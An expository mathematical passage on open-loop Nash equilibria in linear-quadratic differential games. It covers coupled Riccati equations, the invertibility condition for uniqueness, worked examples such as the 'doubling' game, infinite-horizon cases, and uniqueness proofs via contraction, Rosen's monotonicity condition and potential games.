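Minimising player $i$'s Hamiltonian gives $u_i = -R_i^{-1}B_i^\top\lambda_i$. With the abbreviation $S_i = B_iR_i^{-1}B_i^\top$, Pontryagin's conditions become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax - \sum_{j=1}^N S_j\lambda_j, \qquad \frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = -Q_ix - A^\top\lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i(T) = G_i\,x(T).$$

At the end of the game, each costate is a fixed matrix times the state. Starr looked for a solution of the same form at earlier times, $\lambda_i(t) = P_i(t)\,x(t)$. Differentiating this and substituting the equations above gives

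$$\frac{dP_i}{dt}\,x + P_i\Big(A - \sum_j S_jP_j\Big)x = -Q_ix - A^\top P_i\,x.$$

This holds for every $x$ if

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = -A^\top P_i - P_iA - Q_i + P_i\sum_{j=1}^N S_jP_j, \qquad P_i(T) = G_i.$$

These are the coupled *Riccati equations* of the open-loop game, which Starr and Ho published in 1969. Their boundary conditions are all at $T$, so we can solve them backward and then integrate the state forward from $x_0$, which avoids the two-point boundary value problem. The formula $u_i = -R_i^{-1}B_i^\top P_i\,x$ is only a way to calculate a plan here, although it looks like a rule for reacting to the state.

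In the shared-state example, where $N$ players bring one number toward zero, each $P_i$ is the same number $p$. It satisfies $dp/dt = Np^2$ and $p(T) = 1$, so

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+N(T-t)}.$$

The initial price is therefore $x_0/(1+NT)$, as we found before.

The lowest possible cost for a single controller would be $\tfrac12p(0)x_0^2$, but this formula doesn't give each player's cost when there are several. For two players and $T = x_0 = 1$, it equals $\tfrac16$, but each player's cost is $\tfrac19$. The costate takes the other players' plans as fixed, but if the game started farther from zero, they would choose different plans and do part of the extra work. Starr therefore calculates the costs from a separate equation, which is linear once the $P_i$ are known. He also notes that the matrices $P_i$ are generally not symmetric, unlike the Riccati matrix of a single controller.

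### From the final state back to the start

The Riccati equations can break down even when the game has an equilibrium, so it is safer to return to the state and costate equations. These form one linear system:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \lambda_1\\ \vdots\\ \lambda_N\end{pmatrix} = -M\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \lambda_1\\ \vdots\\ \lambda_N\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}-A & S_1 & \cdots & S_N\\ Q_1 & A^\top & & \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \\ Q_N & & & A^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

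with zeros in the empty places. If we knew the final state, we would know the final costates too, and could follow the system backward. The matrix exponential $e^{M\tau}$ does this for a length of time $\tau$. Let $W_0(\tau), W_1(\tau), \dots, W_N(\tau)$ be the $n\times n$ blocks in its top row. Then

$$x(t) = H(T-t)\,x(T), \qquad H(\tau) = W_0(\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^N W_i(\tau)\,G_i.$$

At $t = 0$ this becomes $H(T)\,x(T) = x_0$. Each solution $x(T)$ gives one set of plans that satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, and those plans are an equilibrium because the costs are convex. Engwerda and Weeren (1995) used this in *The open-loop Nash equilibrium in LQ-games revisited* to prove that a two-player game has exactly one open-loop equilibrium from every initial state if and only if $H(T)$ is invertible. They note that the result extends to $N$ players.

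If $H(T)$ has no inverse, the equation has no solution for most initial states. For the others it has infinitely many, because we can add to $x(T)$ any vector that $H(T)$ sends to zero. Eisele (1982), in *Nonexistence and nonuniqueness of open-loop equilibria in linear-quadratic differential games*, had already completely described the set of equilibria in these games and given examples with none and with several.

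This happens at only finitely many horizons below any given length, because the determinant of $H(T)$ is given by a power series in $T$ and equals 1 at $T = 0$, where $H$ is the identity matrix. By continuity, $H(T)$ is also invertible for every sufficiently short horizon.

When the state is a single number, there are no such horizons. Write $s_i$, $q_i$ and $g_i$ for the one-dimensional versions of $S_i$, $Q_i$ and $G_i$. The players affect the state only through the sum $\sum_i s_i\lambda_i$, which behaves like the costate of a single controller. This gives

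$$H(T) = \cosh\mu T + \frac{\sum_i s_ig_i - a}{\mu}\,\sinh\mu T, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{a^2 + \sum_i s_iq_i},$$

which is always positive. (If $\mu = 0$, replace $\sinh(\mu T)/\mu$ with $T$.) Engwerda and Weeren derived the two-player version. In the shared-state example, $H(T) = 1+NT$. In the tug-of-war, $H(1) = 3$, which is why a game that starts at $x_0$ ends at $x_0/3$.

### Each player's own problem

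The test relies on convex costs. Without them, $H(T)$ can be invertible even though the game has no equilibrium. For example, in the game where two players push a shared state away from zero, $G_1 = G_2 = -2$ gives $H(1) = 1-2-2 = -3$, which is invertible, but no equilibrium exists.

To allow such weights, Engwerda adds a side condition. Each player's own Riccati equation,

$$\frac{d\Pi_i}{dt} = -A^\top\Pi_i - \Pi_iA - Q_i + \Pi_iS_i\Pi_i, \qquad \Pi_i(T) = G_i,$$

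must have a symmetric solution on the whole of $[0,T]$. This is the equation that player $i$ would solve if nobody else acted. It is enough to consider that case because the other players' plans change the linear part of player $i$'s cost but not its curvature. In the game of pushing away from zero, $\Pi_i$ becomes infinite half a unit of time before the end, so the condition holds only for $T < \tfrac12$. If $G_i$ and $Q_i$ never give a negative cost, it always holds.

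The *decision operator* of Lukes and Russell separates a player's own problem from the interactions in a similar way. Their paper, *A global theory for linear-quadratic differential games* (1971), works with whole plans instead of states and costates. Suppose that $x_0 = 0$. Given a combination of plans $u$, we can calculate the state path, and then each player's costate. The operator $D$ assigns to $u$ the derivative of each player's cost with respect to that player's own plan:

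$$(Du)_i = R_iu_i + B_i^\top\lambda_i.$$

A different initial state only adds a known function of time, $c_i(t)$, so an equilibrium must satisfy $Du = -c$. Lukes and Russell showed that with convex costs the equilibrium is unique exactly when $D$ is invertible, as Kremer and Ştefan explain in *Non-symmetric Riccati theory and linear quadratic Nash games*.

On a finite horizon, $D$ is invertible exactly when $H(T)$ is. If $H(T)$ sends some nonzero final state to zero, the corresponding plans are nonzero, because they move the state away from zero, and they satisfy $Du = 0$, so $D$ is not invertible. Conversely, any nonzero plans with $Du = 0$ must take the state from zero to a nonzero final state, which $H(T)$ then sends to zero. The matrix $H(T)$ is easier to calculate, but the operator $D$ shows more clearly why invertibility can fail. Some of its blocks describe the effect of each player's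 plan on that player's own derivative, and the others describe the effects of the players on one another. $D$ can have no inverse even when every block of the first kind is invertible.

### When each player wants to be twice as far out

The following game shows how this can happen. Two players control their own positions, $y$ and $z$, with

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = u_1, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = u_2,$$

$$J_1 = \tfrac12\big(y(T)-2z(T)\big)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^Tu_1^2\,dt, \qquad J_2 = \tfrac12\big(z(T)-2y(T)\big)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^Tu_2^2\,dt.$$

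Each player wants to finish at twice the other's final position. These costs are convex in the player's own plan, and each player always has exactly one best response. If player 2 finishes at $z(T)$, player 1 should use the constant control

$$u_1 = \frac{2z(T)-y(0)}{1+T}, \qquad\text{and so finish at}\qquad y(T) = \frac{y(0)+2T\,z(T)}{1+T}.$$

Player 2's response is the same with the positions exchanged. In matrix form, the two conditions are

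$$\begin{pmatrix}1+T & -2T\\ -2T & 1+T\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y(T)\\ z(T)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}y(0)\\ z(0)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left is $H(T)$, and its determinant is $(1-T)(1+3T)$. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium from every initial state, unless $T = 1$.

At $T = 1$, player 1's best response is to finish at $z(1) + \tfrac12y(0)$, and player 2's is to finish at $y(1) + \tfrac12z(0)$. If both start at 1, each wants to finish half a unit to the right of the other, which is impossible. More generally, adding the two conditions shows that no equilibrium exists unless $y(0)+z(0) = 0$.

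If that sum is zero, there are infinitely many equilibria. Suppose both players start at zero. Each player's best response is to finish exactly where the other does, so both finishing at $c$ is an equilibrium for any number $c$. Each player's cost is $c^2$, so both would prefer the equilibrium in which they stay at zero.

The decision operator gives the same result. From a start at zero, the derivatives of the two costs are

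$$u_1 + \int_0^Tu_1\,dt - 2\int_0^Tu_2\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 + \int_0^Tu_2\,dt - 2\int_0^Tu_1\,dt.$$

If both players use the constant control $c$, each derivative equals $(1-T)c$. At $T = 1$ both derivatives are zero, so neither player's cost changes to first order when they move together.

Near $T = 1$ the equilibrium exists but is very sensitive to the horizon. If both players start at 1, each uses the constant control $1/(1-T)$, which is also the position where each finishes:

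| Horizon $T$ | Control of each player | Final position of each | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| 1 | no equilibrium | | |
| 1.1 | −10 | −10 | 105 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |

For $T > 1$ both players cross to the other side of zero. With $T = 2$, a player who expects the rival to finish at −1 would like to finish at −2, but effort adds to the cost, so the player's best choice is to finish at −1. The plans are consistent, though each player moves left only because the other does. If the players began by expecting each other to stay at 1 and adjusted their plans in turn, they would move farther and farther to the right. An equilibrium with a horizon of 0.9 or 1.1 would be a poor basis for a prediction, since a small error in the horizon could reverse the direction in which the players move.

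Bounding the controls changes the result at $T = 1$, as the fixed-point theorem requires. If each control must lie between $-c$ and $c$ and both players start at 1, then in equilibrium both push right at full strength, so the outcome depends entirely on the modeller's choice of $c$.

### Why the Riccati test is too strict

The solution of the Riccati equations can blow up even when the game has an equilibrium. Take $T = 2$ and let both players start at 1. The equilibrium control is −1 for each player, and both positions are $1-t$. But the Riccati solution is $P_i(t) = G_i\,H(2-t)^{-1}$, and $H(2-t)$ has no inverse at $t = 1$, so the solution blows up there as we solve backward from $t = 2$.

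On paths where the two positions are equal, the Riccati formula for the control is

$$u_1 = \frac{y(t)}{t-1}.$$

With $y(t) = 1-t$, it gives −1 at every time except $t = 1$, where it becomes 0/0. The planned controls are still −1 at that time. If both players had started at 3, they would also have been at zero at $t = 1$, but with controls of −3. The state at $t = 1$ therefore does not determine the controls, and no matrix $P_i(1)$ can map the state to the costate. Open-loop players do not need such a matrix, because they fix their plans at the start.

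Engwerda and Weeren used an example of this kind to correct a common claim. They wrote that papers from Starr and Ho onward had often treated the existence of a Riccati solution as the condition for an open-loop equilibrium. With convex costs, a solution guarantees an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can exist without one. Starr's report correctly claims only that a solution is sufficient when costs are convex. A textbook by Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder also stated the theorem correctly, but its proof assumed that each costate is a matrix times the state, which was the point in question.

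In Engwerda and Weeren's example, the matrix has no inverse at $T = 0.1$ but has one at $T = 0.11$. The Riccati equations depend only on the time left until the end, so a solution that breaks down 0.1 before the end cannot extend to a horizon of 0.11. Engwerda and Weeren say that the game has no equilibrium at $T = 0.1$, which is slightly too strong, because it has infinitely many when the second component of the initial state is zero.

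*Computational aspects of the open-loop Nash equilibrium in linear quadratic games* (Engwerda, 1998) states that, for two players, the Riccati equations have a solution on $[0,t_1]$ if and only if the game has exactly one equilibrium from every initial state for every horizon up to $t_1$, not just for $t_1$ itself. In the doubling example, the equations have a solution on $[0,T]$ for every $T < 1$ but for no $T > 1$, even though $T = 1$ is the only horizon at which the game fails to have exactly one equilibrium from every initial state.

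### Conditions that can be checked in advance

Calculating $H(T)$ shows whether it is invertible at one horizon, but some games allow a proof for all horizons. The argument for a one-dimensional state extends to larger systems if all the players move the state in the same directions and their effort costs differ only in scale. Then $S_i = c_iS$ for positive numbers $c_i$, and the state depends on the costates only through $\sum_ic_i\lambda_i$. This sum satisfies the equations of a single controller with weights $\sum_ic_iQ_i$ and $\sum_ic_iG_i$. That controller's problem always has a unique solution, so $H(T)$ is invertible for every $T$, however much the players disagree about where the state should go.

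Engwerda proves a more general version of this result for two players, and states a second one in which their running weights $Q_i$ are proportional instead. The second result needs another condition, because the terminal weights can still cause trouble. Add $\tfrac18(y^2+z^2)$ to each player's running cost in the doubling example. The running weights are then identical and the stated conditions hold. But if the players start at the same position, the initial position is now

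$$y(0) = \big(\cosh(T/2) - 2\sinh(T/2)\big)\,y(T),$$

and the factor in brackets is zero at $T = \ln3\approx1.10$. From a nonzero common starting point, the game has no equilibrium at that horizon. The result does hold if the terminal weights are in the same proportion as the running weights, because the players' costates are then proportional too.

In a linear-quadratic game with convex costs and no disturbances, if an equilibrium exists from every initial state, it is unique for each one. This can fail when each player plans against the disturbance that would be worst for them. Engwerda (2017), in *Robust open-loop Nash equilibria in the noncooperative LQ game revisited*, models this as a game with $2N$ players, $N$ of them imaginary opponents who choose the disturbances. Each real player has a separate copy of the state because the players plan against different disturbances, but all the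 copies must start at the same $x_0$. The equation for the final states needs to be solvable only for these matching starts, so its matrix can be singular even when equilibria exist from every $x_0$. Each $x_0$ then has infinitely many equilibria.

### Games without an end

Economists often let the horizon become infinite so that they don't have to decide when the game ends. The cost becomes

$$J_i = \tfrac12\int_0^\infty\big(x^\top Q_ix + u_i^\top R_iu_i\big)\,dt.$$

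On an infinite horizon, there is no final state and therefore no terminal cost. In *Uniqueness conditions for the affine open-loop linear quadratic differential games*, Engwerda (2008) instead requires the players' plans to bring the state to zero in the long run. He notes that this gives the players a common objective. The requirement also makes the plans available to one player depend on what the other does.

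Suppose that the state grows if nobody acts, and that the players care only about effort:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u_1 + u_2, \qquad x(0) = 1, \qquad J_i = \tfrac12\int_0^\infty u_i^2\,dt.$$

For any two numbers with $c_1+c_2 = 2$, the plans $u_i = -c_ie^{-t}$ are an equilibrium, and the state is $e^{-t}$. To check this for player 1, note that the state can return to zero only if

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t}(u_1+u_2)\,dt = -1.$$

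Given player 2's plan, player 1 must supply the remaining $-c_1/2$, and the control that does so at the lowest cost is proportional to $e^{-t}$. Player $i$'s cost is $c_i^2/4$. The players may share the work equally, at a cost of ¼ each, or player 1 may do all of it, at a cost of 1. Player 2 may even push in the wrong direction, with $c_2 = -1$, so player 1 must compensate with $c_1 = 3$.

For any finite horizon, however long, and positive terminal weights $g_1$ and $g_2$, this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the players' efforts are in the ratio $g_1:g_2$. The terminal costs therefore determine how the players divide the work, and the stability requirement does not replace them.

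For the general two-player game, the number of equilibria depends on how many *modes*, or independent patterns of the state and costates, decay over time. The combined linear system has $3n$ modes, each growing or decaying at its own rate, and only the decaying ones can appear in an equilibrium. If exactly $n$ modes decay and their state components are independent, the initial state determines how much of each is present. If more than $n$ decay, the initial state does not determine all of these amounts. In the example above, $n = 1$ but two modes decay.

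Engwerda proves that there is exactly one equilibrium from every initial state if and only if there are $n$ decaying modes with independent state components, the other $2n$ do not decay, and each player's own infinite-horizon problem has a solution. He also confirms, in this more general setting, Dirk Kremer's result that if equilibria exist from every initial state, there is either one or infinitely many.

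This seems to conflict with an example in Engwerda's 1998 paper that has three equilibria, but the paper considers only equilibria in which the state follows $dx/dt = Fx$ with a constant matrix $F$. One can find these by setting the derivatives in the Riccati equations to zero. The state in the example has two components, and three modes decay. Each solution that makes the state decay uses two of these modes, and all three possible pairs work. If plans may combine all three modes, there are infinitely many equilibria, as Kremer's result requires. Both components of the state would die away without any control in this example, so multiple equilibria can arise even when the system is stable. Astolfi and Sassano's *Constructive design of open-loop Nash equilibrium strategies that admit a feedback synthesis* characterises equilibria whose controls can be written in terms of the state, using a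 fixed-point argument instead of the coupled Riccati equations.

Heavy discounting usually restores uniqueness. Discounting at rate $r$ replaces $A$ with $A-\tfrac12rI$, which makes the state decay faster and the costates grow faster, so exactly $n$ modes decay when $r$ is large enough.

The decision operator also extends to an infinite horizon. For systems that are stable without control, Kremer and Ştefan show that the operator is invertible exactly when the coupled algebraic Riccati equations have a suitable stabilising solution, but they warn that a game can have a unique equilibrium even when the operator has no inverse. These results assume either that the system is already stable or that each player could stabilise it alone. *Open-loop nash equilibria in the non-cooperative infinite-planning horizon LQ game* (2014) gives conditions for equilibria when the players may be able to stabilise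 the system only together.

An infinite horizon can be a poor approximation to a long one. Engwerda's 1998 paper gives an example with no terminal costs and two state components that would decay without control. The game has exactly one equilibrium for every finite horizon, and the matrices that give the initial controls converge as the horizon grows. But if the players kept using the limiting matrices, part of the state would grow at about 3% per unit of time, so the limit is not an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. Only one mode decays, so the infinite-horizon game has an equilibrium only if the initial state lies on one particular line.

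## When is the equilibrium unique?

In a linear-quadratic game, you can tell whether the equilibrium is unique by checking one matrix. Most other games have no such test, and the fixed-point theorem that guarantees an equilibrium does not rule out several. The three common ways to prove uniqueness are to show that the game is too short for the players to affect one another much, to show that their marginal costs satisfy a condition called monotonicity, and to find a single function that all the players are in effect minimising.

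### Short games

In a short game, plans have little time to move the state, so a change in one player's plan has little effect on what the others want to do. To estimate this effect, suppose that $N$ players move one shared number, $dx/dt = u_1 + \dots + u_N$, with costs

$$J_i = K_i(x(T)) + \int_0^T \big(F_i(x) + \ell_i(u_i)\big)\,dt.$$

Let $K_i$ and $F_i$ be convex, with slopes that change by at most $M$ per unit of $x$. Let the effort cost $\ell_i$ be *strongly convex*, meaning its slope rises by at least $c > 0$ per unit of control. The cost $\tfrac12u_i^2$ has $c = 1$. We measure a change $\delta u$ in a plan by $\|\delta u\| = (\int_0^T \delta u^2\,dt)^{1/2}$.

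If the others change their plans while player $i$'s stays fixed, the state shifts by at most $\sqrt T\sum_{j\ne i}\|\delta u_j\|$ at any time. Player $i$'s costate is $K_i'(x(T)) + \int_t^T F_i'(x)\,dr$, so it shifts by at most $M(1+T)$ times as much. Player $i$ then adjusts $u_i$ until the marginal cost $\ell_i'(u_i) + \lambda_i$ is zero again. Each unit of adjustment changes the marginal cost by at least $c$, so the best response changes by at most

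$$\|\delta v_i\| \;\le\; \frac{M\,T(1+T)}{c}\sum_{j\ne i}\|\delta u_j\|.$$

If $(N-1)MT(1+T) < c$, the best-response map is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two combinations of plans by at least a fixed factor. It cannot have two fixed points, because the distance between them would stay the same. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it does have one, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, even if the controls are unbounded.

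Uniqueness does not require convex state costs if the game is short enough, because the effort costs then outweigh the state costs. In one example, two players push a shared state away from zero, with $\dot x = u_1 + u_2$ and $x(0) = 0$, and player $i$ has cost $-x(T)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^T u_i^2\,dt$. For $T < \tfrac12$, the best response to a total push of $b$ by the other player is a total push of $2Tb/(1-2T)$. This map is a contraction for $T < \tfrac14$, so the equilibrium is unique. At $T = \tfrac14$, the best response to $b$ is $b$, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

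*Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) uses a similar argument in the limit of many players. It maps an assumed path of the average state to the path that results when every player responds to it, and this map is a contraction if the horizon is short enough.

Shortening the game weakens only the effects that pass through the state. If each running cost is $\tfrac12u_i^2 + u_1u_2$, a change in one player's control changes the other's best response by the same amount, however short the game is. The estimate also gets worse as $N$ grows. In the shared-state example, where $N$ players bring one number toward zero, a player's best response changes by $T/(1+T)$ times the change in the others' total effort. With ten players, the map is a contraction only for $T < \tfrac18$. In longer games, if all ten respond to a shortfall at once, they overshoot by more than the shortfall.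 Yet this game has exactly one equilibrium for every $N$ and $T$.

### Rosen's condition

In 1965 J. B. Rosen published a uniqueness condition for static games that can handle this case. To apply it to plans, let $D_i(u)$ be the derivative of player $i$'s cost with respect to that player's own plan. At each time it equals $\partial H_i/\partial u_i$, and in a linear-quadratic game it is the decision operator plus a known function of time. The condition is that for any two different combinations of plans $u$ and $v$,

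$$\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T \big(D_i(u) - D_i(v)\big)\cdot(u_i - v_i)\,dt \;>\; 0.$$

With one player, this condition means that the cost is strictly convex. With several, it means that when all players change their controls at once, marginal costs move in the same direction as the controls on balance, though not necessarily for each player.

Suppose that $u$ and $v$ were both equilibria, and that each player's set of plans is convex. Starting from $u$, player $i$ could move slightly toward $v_i$. Since this cannot lower the cost, $\int D_i(u)\cdot(v_i-u_i)\,dt \ge 0$. In the same way, $\int D_i(v)\cdot(u_i-v_i)\,dt \ge 0$. Adding these inequalities over all the players gives

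$$\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T \big(D_i(u) - D_i(v)\big)\cdot(u_i - v_i)\,dt \;\le\; 0,$$

which contradicts the condition.

Rosen also allowed each player's term to have a positive weight, since multiplying a player's cost by a positive number does not change the game. The choice of weights can determine whether the condition holds. Suppose that $dx/dt = u_1+u_2$ and $T = 1$, and that each player has a running cost of $\tfrac12\int u_i^2\,dt$, but only player 1 has a terminal cost, $4x(1)^2$. Player 2's best control is zero whatever player 1 does, so there is one equilibrium. But if player 1's control rises by 1 and player 2's falls by 4, the sum with equal weights is $-23 + 16 = -7$, and the condition fails. If we give player 2's term a weight of 2, the sum is positive for every nonzero change in the controls, and the condition holds.

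With equal weights, Rosen's condition is called *strict monotonicity*, as *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) explains. It ensures that there is at most one equilibrium, but not that one exists. For example, a single player with cost $e^u$ satisfies the condition but can always lower the cost by reducing $u$. *Strong* monotonicity requires the sum to be at least a fixed positive multiple of $\sum_i\|u_i-v_i\|^2$. It guarantees exactly one equilibrium, even when the choices are unbounded. *Continuous time approximation of Nash equilibria* (2020) has a result of this kind for Hilbert spaces, which include the space of plans with finite effort cost.

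A game can be monotone even when the players' interests conflict. In a two-player zero-sum game, the effect of player 2's plan on player 1's marginal cost is equal and opposite to the reverse effect, so the two cancel in the sum. The game is then monotone if each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own plan. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) states that Rosen's condition restricts these cross effects in games equivalent to zero-sum ones. However, the condition does not restrict them when the weights are equal.

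### What monotonicity requires of the costs

Suppose that each player controls a separate position, $dx_i/dt = u_i$, and that $K_i$ and $F_i$ can depend on everyone's position. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two combinations of plans, and $\partial_i$ for the derivative with respect to player $i$'s own position. Integrating the costate by parts turns Rosen's sum into

$$\sum_i\left[\int_0^T \Delta \ell_i'\cdot\Delta u_i\,dt + \int_0^T \Delta(\partial_iF_i)\cdot\Delta x_i\,dt + \Delta(\partial_iK_i)\cdot\Delta x_i(T)\right].$$

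The first term is positive if effort costs are strictly convex. The other terms are nonnegative if the running and terminal costs, viewed as static games in which players choose positions, each satisfy Rosen's condition with $\ge$ in place of $>$. This property is called *displacement monotonicity*. Roughly, a player's own position must affect that player's marginal cost at least as much as the other players' positions do.

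Some failure of monotonicity is tolerable if the game is short. Suppose that the sum for the terminal costs can be negative, but is never below $-C_K|\Delta x|^2$, and that $C_F$ has the same meaning for the running costs. In time $t$, a change in plans can move the positions only so far: $|\Delta x(t)|^2 \le t\sum_i\|\Delta u_i\|^2$. Rosen's sum is therefore at least

$$\big(c - TC_K - \tfrac12T^2C_F\big)\sum_i\|\Delta u_i\|^2,$$

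and the game is strongly monotone if

$$C_K + \tfrac12\,T\,C_F < \frac{c}{T}.$$

Cirant, Jackson and Redaelli (2025), in *A Non-Asymptotic Approach to Monotone Stochastic Differential Games with Many Players*, use this condition for games in which players may have different costs and random noise also moves each player's position. Pontryagin's equations then have exactly one solution, so there is at most one open-loop equilibrium. Cirant and colleagues add that this solution is the equilibrium if one exists. The condition also guarantees that one exists, because applying it to plans that differ for only one player shows that each cost is convex in the player's own plan.

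Several of their bounds do not get worse as players join, provided that $C_K$, $C_F$, $c$ and similar constants stay the same:

- A change in everyone's positions changes the costates by at most a fixed multiple of its size, whatever the number of players or the strength of the noise.
- The open-loop equilibrium is close to one in which each player observes only their own position, if interactions are weak. When each player's cost depends on the average position of the others, the typical distance between the two paths is of order $1/\sqrt N$.
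- The distance to a feedback equilibrium is of order $1/N$ in the same case, but this result needs noise.

The constants in these bounds can still grow with the horizon. Cirant and colleagues also prove similar results under the Lasry–Lions condition, which concerns only the players' effects on one another. Those bounds do not depend on $N$ either, but they grow doubly exponentially as the noise gets weaker.

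If $C_K$ and $C_F$ are zero, the condition holds for every horizon. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* proves that such games have exactly one open-loop equilibrium on any finite horizon if the running costs are also strongly convex, even when the players differ and interact strongly. The effect of the terminal costs on the early controls then fades exponentially as the horizon grows. In the infinite-horizon version, where players care only about their average cost per unit of time, there are many equilibria because what the players do in the first hour does not affect the long-run average. Each player's average cost is the same in all of them.

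In some games, a condition on the choices at each moment is enough to guarantee uniqueness. In the climate model of *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025), two countries play a separate static game at each moment, with a fixed price on climate damage. Admissible plans are an open-loop equilibrium exactly when their choices at almost every moment are an equilibrium of that moment's static game. If each static game has only one equilibrium, so does the whole game.

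### One function for all the players

Adding to $J_i$ a term that depends only on the other players' plans does not change player $i$'s best response, because it changes the cost of all of player $i$'s plans equally. Games that differ only by such terms are *strategically equivalent*. Sometimes adding such terms gives every player the same cost, which turns the game into a single optimisation problem.

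For example, suppose that two countries emit pollution at rates $u_1$ and $u_2$, and that the accumulated stock $x$ decays at a rate $\alpha$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u_1+u_2-\alpha x, \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\big(\tfrac12\varphi x^2 + \tfrac12u_i^2 - \kappa u_i\big)\,dt.$$

Each country gains $\kappa u_i - \tfrac12u_i^2$ from its own emissions and suffers damage $\tfrac12\varphi x^2$ from the stock. Country 2's gain does not appear in country 1's cost, but we can subtract it there without changing country 1's best response, and do the same for country 2. Both countries then have the cost

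$$\Phi = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\big(\tfrac12\varphi x^2 + \tfrac12u_1^2 - \kappa u_1 + \tfrac12u_2^2 - \kappa u_2\big)\,dt.$$

The function $\Phi$ is strictly convex in the two plans together and has exactly one minimiser, which is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium exists, because at any equilibrium no small change in either plan alone lowers $\Phi$ to first order. The same is then true of small changes to both plans at once, and a point with this property minimises a convex function.

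A game is a *potential game* if there is a function $\Phi$ such that, whenever a single player changes plan, the change in $\Phi$ equals the change in that player's cost. In general $\Phi$ is not the players' total cost. In the pollution game, $\Phi$ includes the damage only once, although both countries suffer it. With $\kappa = \varphi = 1$ and $\alpha = \rho = \tfrac12$, the stock settles at 0.8 in equilibrium, but it would settle at about 0.44 if the countries minimised the sum of their costs.

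Even the tug-of-war, where the players pull toward opposite targets, has a potential. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their total pulls,

$$\Phi = \tfrac12(a_1+a_2)^2 - a_1 + a_2 + \tfrac12\int_0^1(u_1^2+u_2^2)\,dt.$$

$\Phi$ has its minimum, $-1$, at the equilibrium $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$. If both players rest, $\Phi$ is 0, although each player's cost is half what it is at the equilibrium.

Smooth costs on convex sets of plans have a potential $\Phi$ when, for every pair of players, a change in player $j$'s plan affects player $i$'s marginal cost in the same way as a change in player $i$'s plan affects player $j$'s. The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to player $i$'s plan is then $D_i$, so strict convexity of $\Phi$ is the same as Rosen's condition with equal weights. Even when $\Phi$ is not convex, any minimiser is an equilibrium, though there may be other equilibria. Prasad and Reddy (2022),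 in *Open-loop potential difference games with inequality constraints*, treat the minimisers as a way to select among several equilibria in discrete-time games. They trace the idea of a potential to work on static games by Robert Rosenthal in 1973 and by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley in 1996.

### Almost a potential

When the players' effects on one another are not quite symmetric, no exact potential exists, but there may be one that is accurate to within $\alpha$, like the function that Hao and Shi minimise to find approximate equilibria. They construct this *α-potential* by scaling all the plans up from zero and adding the marginal costs along the way:

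$$\Phi(u) = \int_0^1\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T D_i(ru)\cdot u_i\,dt\,dr.$$

If the cross effects are symmetric, this is an exact potential. Otherwise $\alpha$ is at most the largest total asymmetry between one player and all the others. For linear-quadratic games, Hao and Shi bound $\alpha$ by $L^2$ times a factor that depends on the differences between the players' cost weights, where $L$ limits the size of each plan. A difference in weights counts in their bound only to the extent that the two players can move the parts of the state involved. In one of their examples, a single player has a small extra cost, of order $1/N^2$, that depends on another's position. Their bound on $\alpha$ is then of order $1/N^2$, while an earlier method gave a bound of order $1/N$.

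The bound covers every plan the players might use, so it can greatly exceed the error at the minimiser. In the doubling example, each player wants to finish at twice the other's position. Suppose player 2 instead wants to finish at 1.8 times player 1's position. Let both start at 1, with $T = \tfrac12$ and controls between −4 and 4. Each player can move at most 2 units either way, so $\alpha = 0.2\times2\times2 = 0.8$. At the minimiser of $\Phi$, their costs are about 2.2 and 1.8, and each could reduce its cost by only about 0.001 by switching to a best response.

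A small $\alpha$ does not make the equilibrium unique, since very different plans can all be approximate equilibria. We still need something like monotonicity for uniqueness.

### The doubling example at longer horizons

The original doubling example has exactly one equilibrium from every initial state unless $T = 1$. All three methods prove this for $T < 1$, and none does for $T > 1$.

If player 2 changes plan by $\delta u_2$, player 1's best response changes by the constant $\frac{2}{1+T}\int_0^T\delta u_2\,dt$. This change has norm at most $\frac{2T}{1+T}\|\delta u_2\|$, with equality when $\delta u_2$ is constant, so the best-response map is a contraction exactly when $T < 1$. The cruder estimate for short games, which leaves out the curvature of a player's own terminal cost, gives a contraction only for $T < \tfrac12$.

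The marginal terminal costs are $y-2z$ for player 1 and $z-2y$ for player 2. If both final positions rise by 1, both marginal costs fall by 1, which gives $C_K = 1$. With $c = 1$ and no running cost on the positions, the sufficient condition for monotonicity is $T < 1$. It is also necessary here, because if both players raise their controls by 1 throughout, Rosen's sum is $2T(1-T)$, which is positive only if $T < 1$. Unequal weights in the sum do not relax the condition. The condition is the same for any number of players if each wants to finish at twice the average position of the others.

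The cross effects are symmetric, so the game has a potential:

$$\Phi = \tfrac12y(T)^2 - 2y(T)z(T) + \tfrac12z(T)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^T(u_1^2+u_2^2)\,dt.$$

Its strict convexity is equivalent to monotonicity, and both hold exactly when $T < 1$. A game that passes either test at one horizon also passes it at every shorter one. Since uniqueness fails at $T = 1$, neither test can establish uniqueness at longer horizons. The invertibility test can, because it is applied to each horizon separately.

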